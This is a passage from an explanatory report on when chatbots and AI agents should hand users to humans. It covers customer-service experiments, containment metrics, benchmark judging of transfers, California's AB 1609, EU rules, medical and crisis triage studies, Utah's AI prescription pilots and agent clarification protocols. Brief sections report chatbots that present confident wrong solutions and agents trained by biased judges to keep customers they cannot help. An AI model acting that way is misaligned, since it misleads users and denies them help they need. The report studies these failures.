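- **Being passed on.** In one version, neither route had a label and the second route always had both stages, so there was no uncertainty. People who cared only about time would have chosen the two-stage route in 5.5 of every 11 decisions. Participants chose it in 4.47 when the stages were short and 4.32 when they were twice as long. (Kagan and colleagues attach these figures to the other route, evidently by mistake.)
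- **Uncertainty.** When the first stage could either succeed or fail, participants chose that route even less often, although the average times were the same.
- **The chatbot itself.** Labelling the routes "live agent" and "chatbot" made a significant difference only when the stages were long.

Kagan and colleagues call the combination of the first two *gatekeeper aversion*. People seemed to have little against chatbots themselves. In a separate test where a chatbot and an agent performed identically, 56 of 113 participants chose the agent. Most of the reluctance came from the risk of having to start again with someone else.

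People may mind a chatbot more than the results with labels suggest. In the third experiment, research assistants acted as the live agents in a real chat, and participants chose the chatbot about 7 percentage points less often than when the live agent was only a label on a screen.

The waits in all three experiments were much shorter than most real ones. Doubling the times lowered use of the two-stage route by 4.4 points, so the aversion could be stronger in a twenty-minute queue, but stages of 20 and 40 seconds are too short to establish that. The aversion may also be reasonable, since someone with a ten-minute break might prefer a certain wait of nine minutes to one that averages eight but sometimes takes fifteen.

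### Persuading customers to try it

The second experiment tested two ways of making the chatbot more attractive without improving it. One was to show the average total time for each route. This raised the share of people choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when the stages were long, but made no significant difference when they were short.

A real service could do the same. Suppose customers wait 12 minutes for an agent and then talk for 5, and the chatbot solves 60% of such requests in 2 minutes. Going straight to the agent takes 17 minutes, and trying the chatbot first takes an average of 2 + 0.4 × 17 = 8.8 minutes. Most customers would probably try the chatbot if they saw those two numbers, and that would be the right choice as long as the 60% was accurate.

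The other change was whether the chatbot disclosed its limits. In the main version, it said when it couldn't solve a problem. In the comparison version, it always offered a solution, which might be wrong. With short stages, disclosure raised use of the chatbot by about 5 to 10 points in the decisions where the chatbot was the faster route. With long stages, disclosure had no detectable effect. It would still be worthwhile, because a customer who gets a plausible but wrong solution may never ask for a person.

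Participants also chose the chatbot more often when the queue after a failure was shorter. This suggests letting customers join the queue ahead of people who never tried the chatbot if it has failed them. Kagan and colleagues tested this policy only in a model of a service, based on their participants' preferences, in which customers waited 10% less for an agent if the chatbot had failed them. The largest saving in staffing costs was between 11.5% and 14.7%, depending on how good the chatbot was. Adding the waiting times and the candour brought the largest saving to 19.7%, for a chatbot that succeeded half the time.

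In the model, the savings almost disappeared when queues were very short, because everyone wanted the agent anyway, and when queues were very long, because most people had already chosen the chatbot. Giving some customers priority also makes others wait longer. That seems fair when the company has already used up some of the prioritized customers' time. But customers who know the chatbot can't help them would have to waste a minute on it to get a better place in the queue.

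### Counting customers who give up

A company that judges its chatbot by the containment rate can improve the figure more cheaply by making employees harder to reach. Suppose 100 customers contact the company, the chatbot can solve 50 of their problems, and employees solve 90% of the problems they receive. If the company removes the button for reaching a person, customers have to find another way to reach one.

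| | With the button | Without the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 50 | 50 |
| Customer gives up | 0 | 30 |
| Employee takes over | 50 | 20 |
| Containment rate | 50% | 80% |
| Problems solved | 95 | 68 |

The chatbot is as good as before, but containment has risen by 30 points and 27 more customers leave with an unsolved problem. If 20 of the 30 who gave up try again the next day and give up again, the company has contained 100 of 120 contacts, and its containment rate rises further, to 83%, because the repeat failures also count as contained.

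Kagan and colleagues cite an industry estimate that chatbots save up to $0.70 per contact. At that rate, the company saves at most $21 on the 30 customers who gave up, probably less than it loses if even one of them leaves. But the customer service department sees the saving in its budget immediately, while the loss comes later and falls on another department's budget.

Inflated containment figures would also make the waiting-time message misleading. A company that counted contained contacts as solved would tell customers that its chatbot succeeds 80% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Customers who believed the message would choose the chatbot too often, and those who learned the true figure would presumably trust the next message less.

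Counting repeat contacts within a week, as in the Alibaba experiment, identifies some of the customers who gave up, but not those who went to a competitor or believed a wrong answer. A company therefore needs to check its records for a sample of the conversations that the system handled without a person, or ask those customers whether the system solved their problem.

### How benchmarks score transfers

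The same mistake can occur in tests of language-model agents. AgentChangeBench counts any transfer to a person as a failure to recover, and a scoring rule designed to be fairer can have problems too.

Purwar and Choudhary (2026), in *MM-tau-p2*, tested agents on simulated telecom and retail customers, by text and by voice. They work at Sprinklr, which sells customer service software. They used a second language model to judge from each conversation how many of the customer's problems the agent had solved. In some telecom tasks, the customer's SIM card was locked and the agent could not unlock it, so the correct outcome was to transfer the customer to a person.

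The judges were inconsistent about whether a transfer to a person counted as success. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 marked the task as successful because the agent had found the cause and transferred the customer appropriately. In another assessment of much the same behaviour, it marked the task as failed because a person had to finish it. The instructions already allowed a transfer when the agent couldn't take the necessary action. Purwar and Choudhary rewrote them to mention locked SIM cards explicitly, which resolved some of the contradictions, but three remained.

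GPT-5 was a more lenient judge than GPT-4.1. It accepted most transfers, including some that should have counted as failures, on the grounds that the agent had tried everything it could. In the telecom tasks by voice, changing only the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised pass rates by up to 17 percentage points, a larger gap than many companies would need to choose one agent over another.

These errors occur mostly on hard tasks, because those are more likely to need a person. If the judge tends to reject transfers, a developer who trains an agent on its verdicts will teach the agent to keep customers it can't help. Purwar and Choudhary also instructed their own agents not to transfer too early, which is reasonable when an agent gives up too easily but could make it more likely to keep customers it can't help.

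They suggest giving the judge a list of the actions the task requires and a record of those the agent took. This should help with locked SIM cards if the list includes the transfer. Ordinary code could compare the two lists without a judge, but requiring an exact match can wrongly fail an agent. In one retail task, the simulated customer dropped a product earlier than the script expected, so the agent had no reason to look it up, and the test marked the missing step as a failure.

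Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a simpler measure for one of their tests. The test has 371 conversations, each labeled true or false for escalation. A program's score is the share of labels it gets right, so missing a necessary transfer and making a needless one both count as errors.

Mazza and Levi's method breaks a written policy into small questions that a cheap model can answer, and ordinary code combines the answers. This suits a rule such as "transfer the customer after the fourth request", because the model only has to recognise each request for a person and the code counts them. They report that verdicts made this way hardly changed when they ran the program again, whereas reasoning models reversed a substantial share of theirs.

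Accuracy alone can hide a bad policy because it treats missed and unnecessary transfers as equally serious. If 20 of 100 conversations need a person, an agent that never transfers anyone is 80% accurate. An agent that transfers 40 customers, including all 20 who need it, is also 80% accurate.

| | Never transfers | Transfers 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed transfers | 20 | 0 |
| Needless transfers | 0 | 20 |
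| Containment rate | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Total cost, if a missed transfer is five times as bad | 100 | 20 |

The first agent scores better on containment, and the two score the same on accuracy. The agent that gets everyone to the help they need comes out ahead only in the last row, and that result depends on the assumed ratio of five to one. A benchmark could report the two kinds of error separately, so that a bank and a cinema could each apply their own ratio.

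### California's right to a person

In January 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced a California bill, AB 1609, that would have required large companies to provide a live representative within five minutes of a request. The governor signed a much weaker version on September 28. It applies from January 1, 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

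GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) has the full text of the law, which covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During regular business hours, these companies must give customers in California a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where they provide customer service. Customers may ask by any commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request, so a key on a phone menu is enough. The duty applies to phone menus as well as AI chatbots.

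The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once the customer has reached someone, no single hold should exceed 15 minutes, and the total time on hold and in queues should not exceed an hour. Companies also may not pass a chatbot off as a human.

Most of the original bill's firm limits were gone by then. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, and ten other industry groups had objected to the March version in a letter, and the final law addresses many of their complaints.

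| | March 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a person | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The company's regular business hours |
| Phone service | Apparently compulsory | Not compulsory for companies without it |
| Standard | Fixed limits | Good-faith effort |

The appointment option matters most because it lets a company comply without ever connecting anyone within 15 minutes, as long as it books a call for the next business day. For a question about a delivery, that may be better than waiting on hold. But it could be bad for our customer with a strange card charge, since a thief may still be using the card, and the law doesn't require companies to put urgent cases first.

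The law also doesn't require the person who answers to be able to solve the problem. A company would meet the deadline even if that person could only read out the same help page.

CalChamber asked for an explicit assurance that companies could try a chatbot before connecting the customer to a person. The final text doesn't give that assurance, but it doesn't forbid the practice either. The simulated bank's policy lets the agent put off a transfer until the customer's fourth request. That policy might still comply if the customer asked four times in quick succession, because the company has 15 minutes from the request.

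Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each customer left waiting counts separately, leaving a thousand waiting could cost a company nearly $10 million. If the whole practice counts as one violation, it could cost $5,000, an insignificant amount for a company of this size.

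The law has many exceptions. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law doesn't cover credit reporting agencies or hospitals' communications about care or billing. Phone and water companies are exempt if they comply with the state's older service rules for their industries. A company isn't at fault if an emergency or something else beyond its reasonable control prevents it from complying.

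### Cost, queues and rushed employees

CalChamber argued that the March version would force each business to hire hundreds of people, raise prices and rush employees through difficult calls. It gave no estimate of the total cost. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also called the five-minute deadline too rigid, but accepted that customers can find it hard to reach a person.

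Companies had a point that a deadline for reaching a person can require more staff. Suppose a company receives 60 calls in its busiest hour and 36 in each of the other seven hours of the day, and each call takes an employee ten minutes. If calls arrive at an even pace, eight employees can handle 48 an hour, so 12 callers are waiting at the end of the busiest hour and the last of them waits 15 minutes. Keeping every wait under five minutes takes ten employees. If the company can book callbacks for later in the day, seven are enough.

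In this example, the five-minute limit would have required a quarter more staff than the 15-minute one, and employees would have sat idle for much of the day. Real calls arrive unevenly, so either limit would require more staff in practice. The appointment option avoids most of the cost because customers wait for a scheduled time instead of waiting on hold.

CalChamber's best example of employees being rushed was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. An employee who hurries the document check could let a fraudster take the money. But the final law limits how long a customer waits on hold, not how long an employee may spend on the case. An employee who needs two days to verify a death certificate can end the call and phone back.

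The employee still has to end one call before taking the next, so a deadline for answering new callers could shorten the current conversation. The good-faith standard reduces this pressure, since a company that staffs its lines sensibly shouldn't face a penalty for missing the deadline one afternoon.

Some objections were to provisions no longer in the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the June version, quotes the industry group InternetWorks as saying that the bill would require phone support and treat free apps like paid subscriptions. But that version excluded services with a free option and didn't require phone support from companies that had never offered it.

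InternetWorks also argued that companies would drop useful chatbots in favour of help pages and forums to avoid the duty. The final wording makes that less likely, because the duty to offer a person applies whether or not a company has a chatbot. A company might still steer customers towards email, where the 15-minute limit doesn't apply.

The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union that stands to gain if companies keep more call centre staff. A coalition of unions argued that chatbots get stuck in loops and make people spend hours away from work. That fits the experience of many customers, but it doesn't show that a 15-minute limit is the right remedy.

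The committee also quoted a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or longer, which together make up less than a quarter of everyone surveyed. Most people who say they want a person would therefore stop waiting well before California's 15 minutes ran out.

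A right to reach a person could also make the queue longer. Because of gatekeeper aversion, some customers will probably use it even when the chatbot would be quicker, which delays everyone behind them. Companies can reduce this without hiding the option by showing the current wait and by not sending people to the back of the queue when the chatbot fails. The law allows both measures but doesn't require them. It isn't in force yet, so its effect on waits and prices is unknown.

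### The European Union

In July 2026, Wilson reported for the Irish radio station Newstalk that new EU rules would soon let shoppers insist on talking to a person (*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*). The actual right is probably much narrower.

Wilson didn't name the rules, but said that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing them, so they are probably those in Directive (EU) 2023/2673. This directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts* (2023), covers financial contracts that customers make at a distance, such as online or by phone. According to a European Parliament summary, customers of companies that use chatbots or automated financial advice have the right to request human intervention to better understand how the contract would affect their finances.

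That would help someone deciding whether to take out a loan, but it doesn't obviously help someone disputing a card charge months after opening the account, and it doesn't cover someone returning a pair of shoes. Statement's *EU Seeks to Guarantee Consumer Rights*, a commentary opposed to the rules, describes the right more broadly than the Parliament's summary does, as also covering customer service from financial institutions. Both treat it as a rule for financial services, not for shops in general.

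A directive requires EU countries to change their own laws, and the deadline for this one was December 19, 2025. If this is the directive that Wilson meant, Ireland was still working on it more than six months later. The same directive also requires a button for cancelling online purchases, and DigitalGenius' *The EU's New "Withdrawal Button"* gives June 19, 2026 as the starting date for that duty. The right to a person probably started on the same day in countries that had changed their laws by then.

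Outside finance, EU customers have weaker protection. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, companies can't make a chatbot their only means of contact because older consumer laws require them to provide traditional channels as well. But a phone number somewhere on the site doesn't guarantee that a customer can switch from the chatbot to a person, and the blog notes that a European Commission review identified the lack of a general right to human contact as a gap.

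On November 11, 2026, the European Commission published its proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, which covers manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive products. One article would prohibit companies from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A court might apply that to a company that deliberately hides its contact button, although a button that is merely hard to find would be a more difficult case.

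The proposal changes nothing for customers yet. Parliament and the EU's member governments have not yet taken positions on it, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that it would not apply until 12 months after it comes into force.

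## Health, crisis and child users

Someone who follows wrong advice about a medicine may be badly hurt before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a shopper who gets the wrong refund can usually complain and get the rest later. The earlier reasoning, which weighs errors by their likelihood and harm, therefore favours restricting the system or involving a person, even if the system is right most of the time. But a restriction can also do harm, for example when a menu leaves out the symptom that would have revealed an emergency.

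### Medical questions for voice assistants

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had 54 people put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Participants tried two questions about medicines and one emergency with each assistant. They read a description of each problem, handed it back, and had five minutes to get an answer by asking in their own words. A researcher asked what they would do next, and a doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm that could follow.

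Participants gave up or ran out of time on 226 of the 394 tasks. On the other 168, they settled on an action, and 49 of those actions (29%) could have caused harm, including 27 (16%) that could have killed someone.

| Assistant | Tasks | Tasks that ended in an action | Potentially harmful actions | Harmful share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 35% |
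| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 18% |

Siri led to the most harmful actions, mainly because it answered participants far more often than the other assistants did. Alexa led to few because it rarely gave them an answer. The median trust rating was 6 out of 7 for Siri, 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa, so participants' trust mostly reflected how often an assistant gave them something to act on.

In one task, the participant was taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and wanted to know how many drinks were safe. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded it was fine to drink until then. Another participant had to find out whether ginseng was safe with the blood thinner Coumadin. Alexa correctly defined each word, and the participant decided the combination was safe.

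People also dropped important details after a failure. One participant told Siri about a man who had held his chest and fallen down, and Siri garbled the sentence. The participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down" and found first aid advice for falls.

The harm rates don't apply to everyday use, because Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants, and the judges assumed the worst outcome. A current language model would probably handle the opioid question much better. But in the most common type of harmful case, the participant left something out and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. Better language understanding won't fix that unless the assistant also asks for the missing information.

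### The case for menus

Bickmore and colleagues argued that systems for patients should limit what people can enter or confirm it before recommending anything. Given the technology of 2018, they wanted health counselling systems not to let patients answer in their own words, even when the question was narrow. With multiple-choice answers, developers can check every path through the conversation in advance, and patients can see what the system can handle.

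Woebot, a depression counselling program, mostly had users pick from fixed choices but sometimes asked them to type their negative thoughts. If a user typed that they intended to kill themselves, the program could reply, "All of these thoughts are great to work on."

A menu could have prevented many of the errors in the study, for example by requiring everyone to state whether they take a blood thinner. The experiment is good evidence against using those three assistants for medical advice, but only indirect evidence for using a menu, because it didn't include one.

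Traditional online symptom checkers typically take people through structured questions, so their results give some idea of how well that approach works. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the checkers' diagnostic accuracy at 20–40%. In a 2015 review of 23 symptom checkers, the right diagnosis came first in only 34% of evaluations. Symptom checkers detected emergencies more reliably than ordinary people, but they weren't consistently more accurate overall.

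Some of those errors probably came from weak diagnostic software and would have occurred with free wording too. Still, checking every path in advance doesn't help a patient whose main symptom isn't on any of them.

### Getting the facts from the patient

Language models contain far more medical knowledge than symptom checkers, but people don't necessarily benefit from it. Bean and colleagues tested this in an Oxford-led randomised study of the public. According to Breda and colleagues, models included the right condition among their top three about 95% of the time when given written medical cases directly. The figure was 34.5% when laypeople had to pass on the details in conversation. Breda and colleagues attribute most of the drop to details that people left out or got wrong.

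Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, then tested whether an assistant does better if it asks for the details. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most chatbots. Two versions worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when the problem started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions.

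All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the user-led version, by an average of 27.57%. The user-led version therefore included the right diagnosis in its list of five about 59% of the time if that gain is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points. With the doctors' questions, the figure was 77.5%, compared with 72.1% when the model chose what to ask, though that difference could be due to chance.

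The result weakens the case for menus, because users of these versions could still describe their symptoms however they liked. The system only led the conversation and chose the subjects. A fixed list of questions prompts users for details they might forget almost as well as a menu does, and it lets them report symptoms that no designer expected.

The 77.5% isn't directly comparable with Bean and colleagues' 34.5%. Fitbit users described their own illnesses, which is probably easier than passing on a case one has just read, and the assistant had five guesses instead of three. Only 1,228 of the users reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and some may have remembered it wrongly. The study also measured only whether the right condition was on the list, and someone could see it there and still decide to stay at home.

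### Recognising emergencies

Knowing how soon to see a doctor can matter more to a patient than having the right diagnosis. *Triage* means sorting patients by urgency, and *under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs.

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). For each variant, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies (52%), it recommended waiting a day or two.

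That figure comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, so it shouldn't be read as a general rate. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 answers. It seems to recognise well-known emergencies but miss those where the danger depends on how the illness is developing.

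In the test, the chatbot also could not ask clarifying questions and had to answer with one of four letters. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this format on other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could use its own words. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

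But the effect reversed on the original cases. Six models under-triaged the four emergencies 17% of the time in the original format, 21% when they answered a patient's message by choosing a letter, and 50% when they answered the same message freely. All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as "within 24–48 hours". Many free answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present.

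A fixed set of answers can therefore force a model to give a definite answer when it would otherwise hedge, or hide good advice that it would have given in its own words. A patient might do better with a combination, such as a free conversation that has to end in one of four clear instructions, but neither study tested this.

Newer models still sometimes recommend care that isn't urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 did this in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

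### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to adults who haven't seen a doctor. The starting price is $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

In a Utah pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions, patients fill in a health questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. Patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026).

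The pilot combines this short list of actions with human review, which becomes lighter in stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review each prescription afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Review a sample |

Accounts of the later reviews differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, describes reviews at least once a week, then a 10% sample each month. The company also says physicians check every third-stage case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

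Only the first stage protects each patient from a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may have started the treatment before a physician sees the mistake, and in the third, physicians never review most prescriptions. Reviewing a sample works better for finding repeated faults. If the software made the same error in 1 of every 50 prescriptions, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one example, though the physician would still have to recognise it.

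ABC News reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage. The agreement target is fairly demanding. If physicians agreed with only 90% of the software's prescriptions in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. But physicians who see the software's choice first may be inclined to accept it. The test would be better if they chose a treatment before seeing the software's answer.

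The second target is weaker. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The rate for acne creams is surely much lower, so the short list of treatments probably protects patients more than this target does. The list doesn't protect someone whose rash only looks like acne, since they would get a fairly harmless cream while the real problem went untreated.

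Utah's earlier pilot involves riskier medicines. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend that pilot immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still approving every renewal. It adds that the software must pass to a physician any case that is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review.

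The state's first answer covers only the first stage, but the board was worried about renewals without a doctor's oversight, which come later. The consumer group Public Citizen similarly objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The automatic transfers remain in every stage, but they work only if the software detects that a case is unusual.

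Nolla's patients have some legal protection. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

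### Suicide and other crises

When a user of a general chatbot seems to be in danger, there is usually nobody to take over the conversation. The chatbot can make a *referral*, meaning it tells the user where to get help, but the user still has to call the helpline.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, added in May 2026, that lets adults name a friend, relative or carer as a contact, who has to accept the role. If OpenAI's monitoring software finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they also see a serious risk, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in with the user, without any details of the chat.

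The review reduces false alarms, which could embarrass users or make them hide their feelings from the chatbot next time. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, but that is too slow for someone in immediate danger, so ChatGPT still points users to helplines and emergency services. The feature also helps only people who set it up beforehand, and some of those at greatest risk may have nobody to name.

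All of this depends on the system noticing the danger. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health's crisis line banner appeared unpredictably. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone is safe. In further tests, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought of a method than for patients who had.

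A broader test had better results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. In all 23, the chatbot still recommended an assessment within 24–48 hours and rated its confidence as high, so a rule that handed only low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

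The messages were unusually complete, typically over 500 words and containing every fact the chatbot needed. A real person in crisis might write one vague sentence. The chatbot would then have to ask what was wrong, and the test didn't measure how well it does that.

Recognising a crisis also doesn't guarantee a good response. *Large language models for late-life depression* scored answers to 30 crisis cases for completeness. ChatGPT gave a complete response in 12, Gemini in 8 and the Chinese chatbot Doubao in 4.

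### When referrals do harm

Of the 786 wrong answers that Weilnhammer and colleagues counted, 763 recommended care that was too urgent. The chatbots did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week, putting only about a fifth of those cases in the right category. An overly urgent recommendation is less dangerous than a missed emergency, but can be far more common.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 1,000 users are in an emergency. A chatbot that catches 95% of emergencies sends 19 of them for immediate help. If it also sends 10% of the other users, that adds 98 people, and only about one in six of those sent needs to go. If the emergency department is already full, the extra 98 might make the 19 wait longer.

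Chatbots aren't always this cautious. In the two benchmarks that tested depression in older people and breathing problems, most models under-triaged more often than they over-triaged. A company that makes its chatbot more cautious because of one test could therefore make it worse on other conditions.

A referral can also end a conversation that was helping. Someone who has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts for the first time may feel rejected if it gives them a phone number and refuses to continue. If they don't call, they lose the conversation without getting any help from the referral. A chatbot could instead give the number, explain the reason for concern and keep talking while the person decides. This argument rests more on common sense than on evidence, and a chatbot that is easy to talk to could also delay a call that the person needs to make.

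OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects people against suicide, which is a good reason to try alerts. Its announcement has no figures on how many users or contacts act on the alerts. To find out whether referrals work, a company would have to ask users afterwards whether they reached someone. It could randomly vary the wording of the referral, or whether the chatbot offers to stay in the conversation, but it couldn't ethically withhold help from half the users.

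### Chatbots and under-18s

Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, chose a much broader restriction. In October 2025, it announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for everyone under 18 by November 25, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks. It said it would build other activities for them, such as making videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force since November 25.

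The restriction applies whatever the user is talking about, so the company doesn't have to recognise a crisis before it acts. That is an advantage, given how unpredictably ChatGPT Health's banner appeared. But the company does have to recognise children, and a teenager who passes as an adult keeps access to open-ended chat. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks, although child safety advocates praised the decision, which came after families had filed a growing number of lawsuits.

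The restriction also takes the chat away from teenagers it wasn't harming, including any who found it easier to practise a difficult conversation there than to have it with a parent. Some teenagers may move to another chatbot with fewer protections. A fall in teenagers' use of Character.AI would show that the restriction was working as designed, but not that teenagers were safer. To measure their safety, researchers would have to follow the teenagers, including those who switched to other chatbots.

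In December 2024, Utah signed an agreement with ElizaChat, the developer of a mental wellness app for students, allowing its chatbot to keep talking with teenagers under supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* reports that the company must have a procedure for referring severe cases to trusted adults. If the app has conversations that legally require a licensed therapist, the company has 30 days to fix the problem.

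This lets students who benefit from the conversation continue it, but the app must again be able to recognise a severe case. The choice of trusted adult also matters. A parent is often the right person to alert, but a student who is afraid of a parent may need a school counsellor instead, and may stop confiding in the app if it could alert the wrong adult.

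## General-purpose assistants and agents

Unlike a bank's chatbot, a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually has no set list of tasks. People ask it to plan a trip, tidy a mailbox or write a program. It also usually has no company employees who can take over when it gets stuck. If a shop's support line might be able to help, the assistant can't transfer the user and can only suggest calling, much as a chatbot gives someone in crisis a helpline number.

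The assistant mostly has to defer to the user. Users are the best judges of what they want, but they may know much less about how to get it. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program may not be able to tell a harmless command from one that deletes their files. So whether asking the user helps depends largely on the question.

### Cancelling "my order"

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to their shopping account, "Cancel my order." The account has two open orders, a $40 lamp that ships tonight and a $600 desk that ships in three weeks.

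The agent can ask which purchase the user means and offer the lamp, the desk or both as options. This works better than most phone menus because the options come from the user's own account, so the user only has to recognise what they bought. The agent should still accept other answers, since the user may mean an order from a different shop.

If the agent thinks it knows the answer, it can ask for confirmation just before the irreversible step. A user who has the lamp in mind will say yes to "Shall I go ahead?" even when the agent is about to cancel the desk. Asking "Cancel the $600 desk? The sale has ended, so reordering would cost more" gives the user a chance to notice the mistake.

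If an online shop asks for a password or charges a cancellation fee, an agent can return control of the browser to the user, who logs in or pays and then lets the agent continue. The agent never handles the password and the user sees the page before paying, but the user has to be at the screen.

The agent can also stop and report that it found two orders and cancelled neither. This avoids cancelling the desk by mistake, but the lamp will ship tonight. If the shop takes cancellations only by phone, the agent can only refer the user to the shop, ideally with the order number and a sentence explaining the request.

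Asking the user a question takes a few seconds if they are watching, but it can stall the whole task if they are asleep.

### Questions with a deadline and a default

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for exchanges between agents and people. In one example, a support agent finds that a customer who mentioned cancelling one order has two. The agent sends a "whisper", a narrow question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. The system logs the question and answer, and participants can add to the log but shouldn't be able to rewrite it unnoticed.

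When the user is asleep, the agent follows its default. If the default is to cancel the most recent order, the agent might cancel the wrong one. If the default is to cancel neither, the user can still cancel the desk in the morning, but it will be too late to cancel the lamp. Doing nothing is usually easier to undo, except when the chance to cancel runs out overnight. CHAP leaves the choice of default to whoever builds the system.

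An agent can also record an *abstention*, which here means declining to make a decision, and give a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. A user who sees the category can then supply the missing evidence or grant the authority. Without it, the user could mistake the abstention for a crash or a slow connection.

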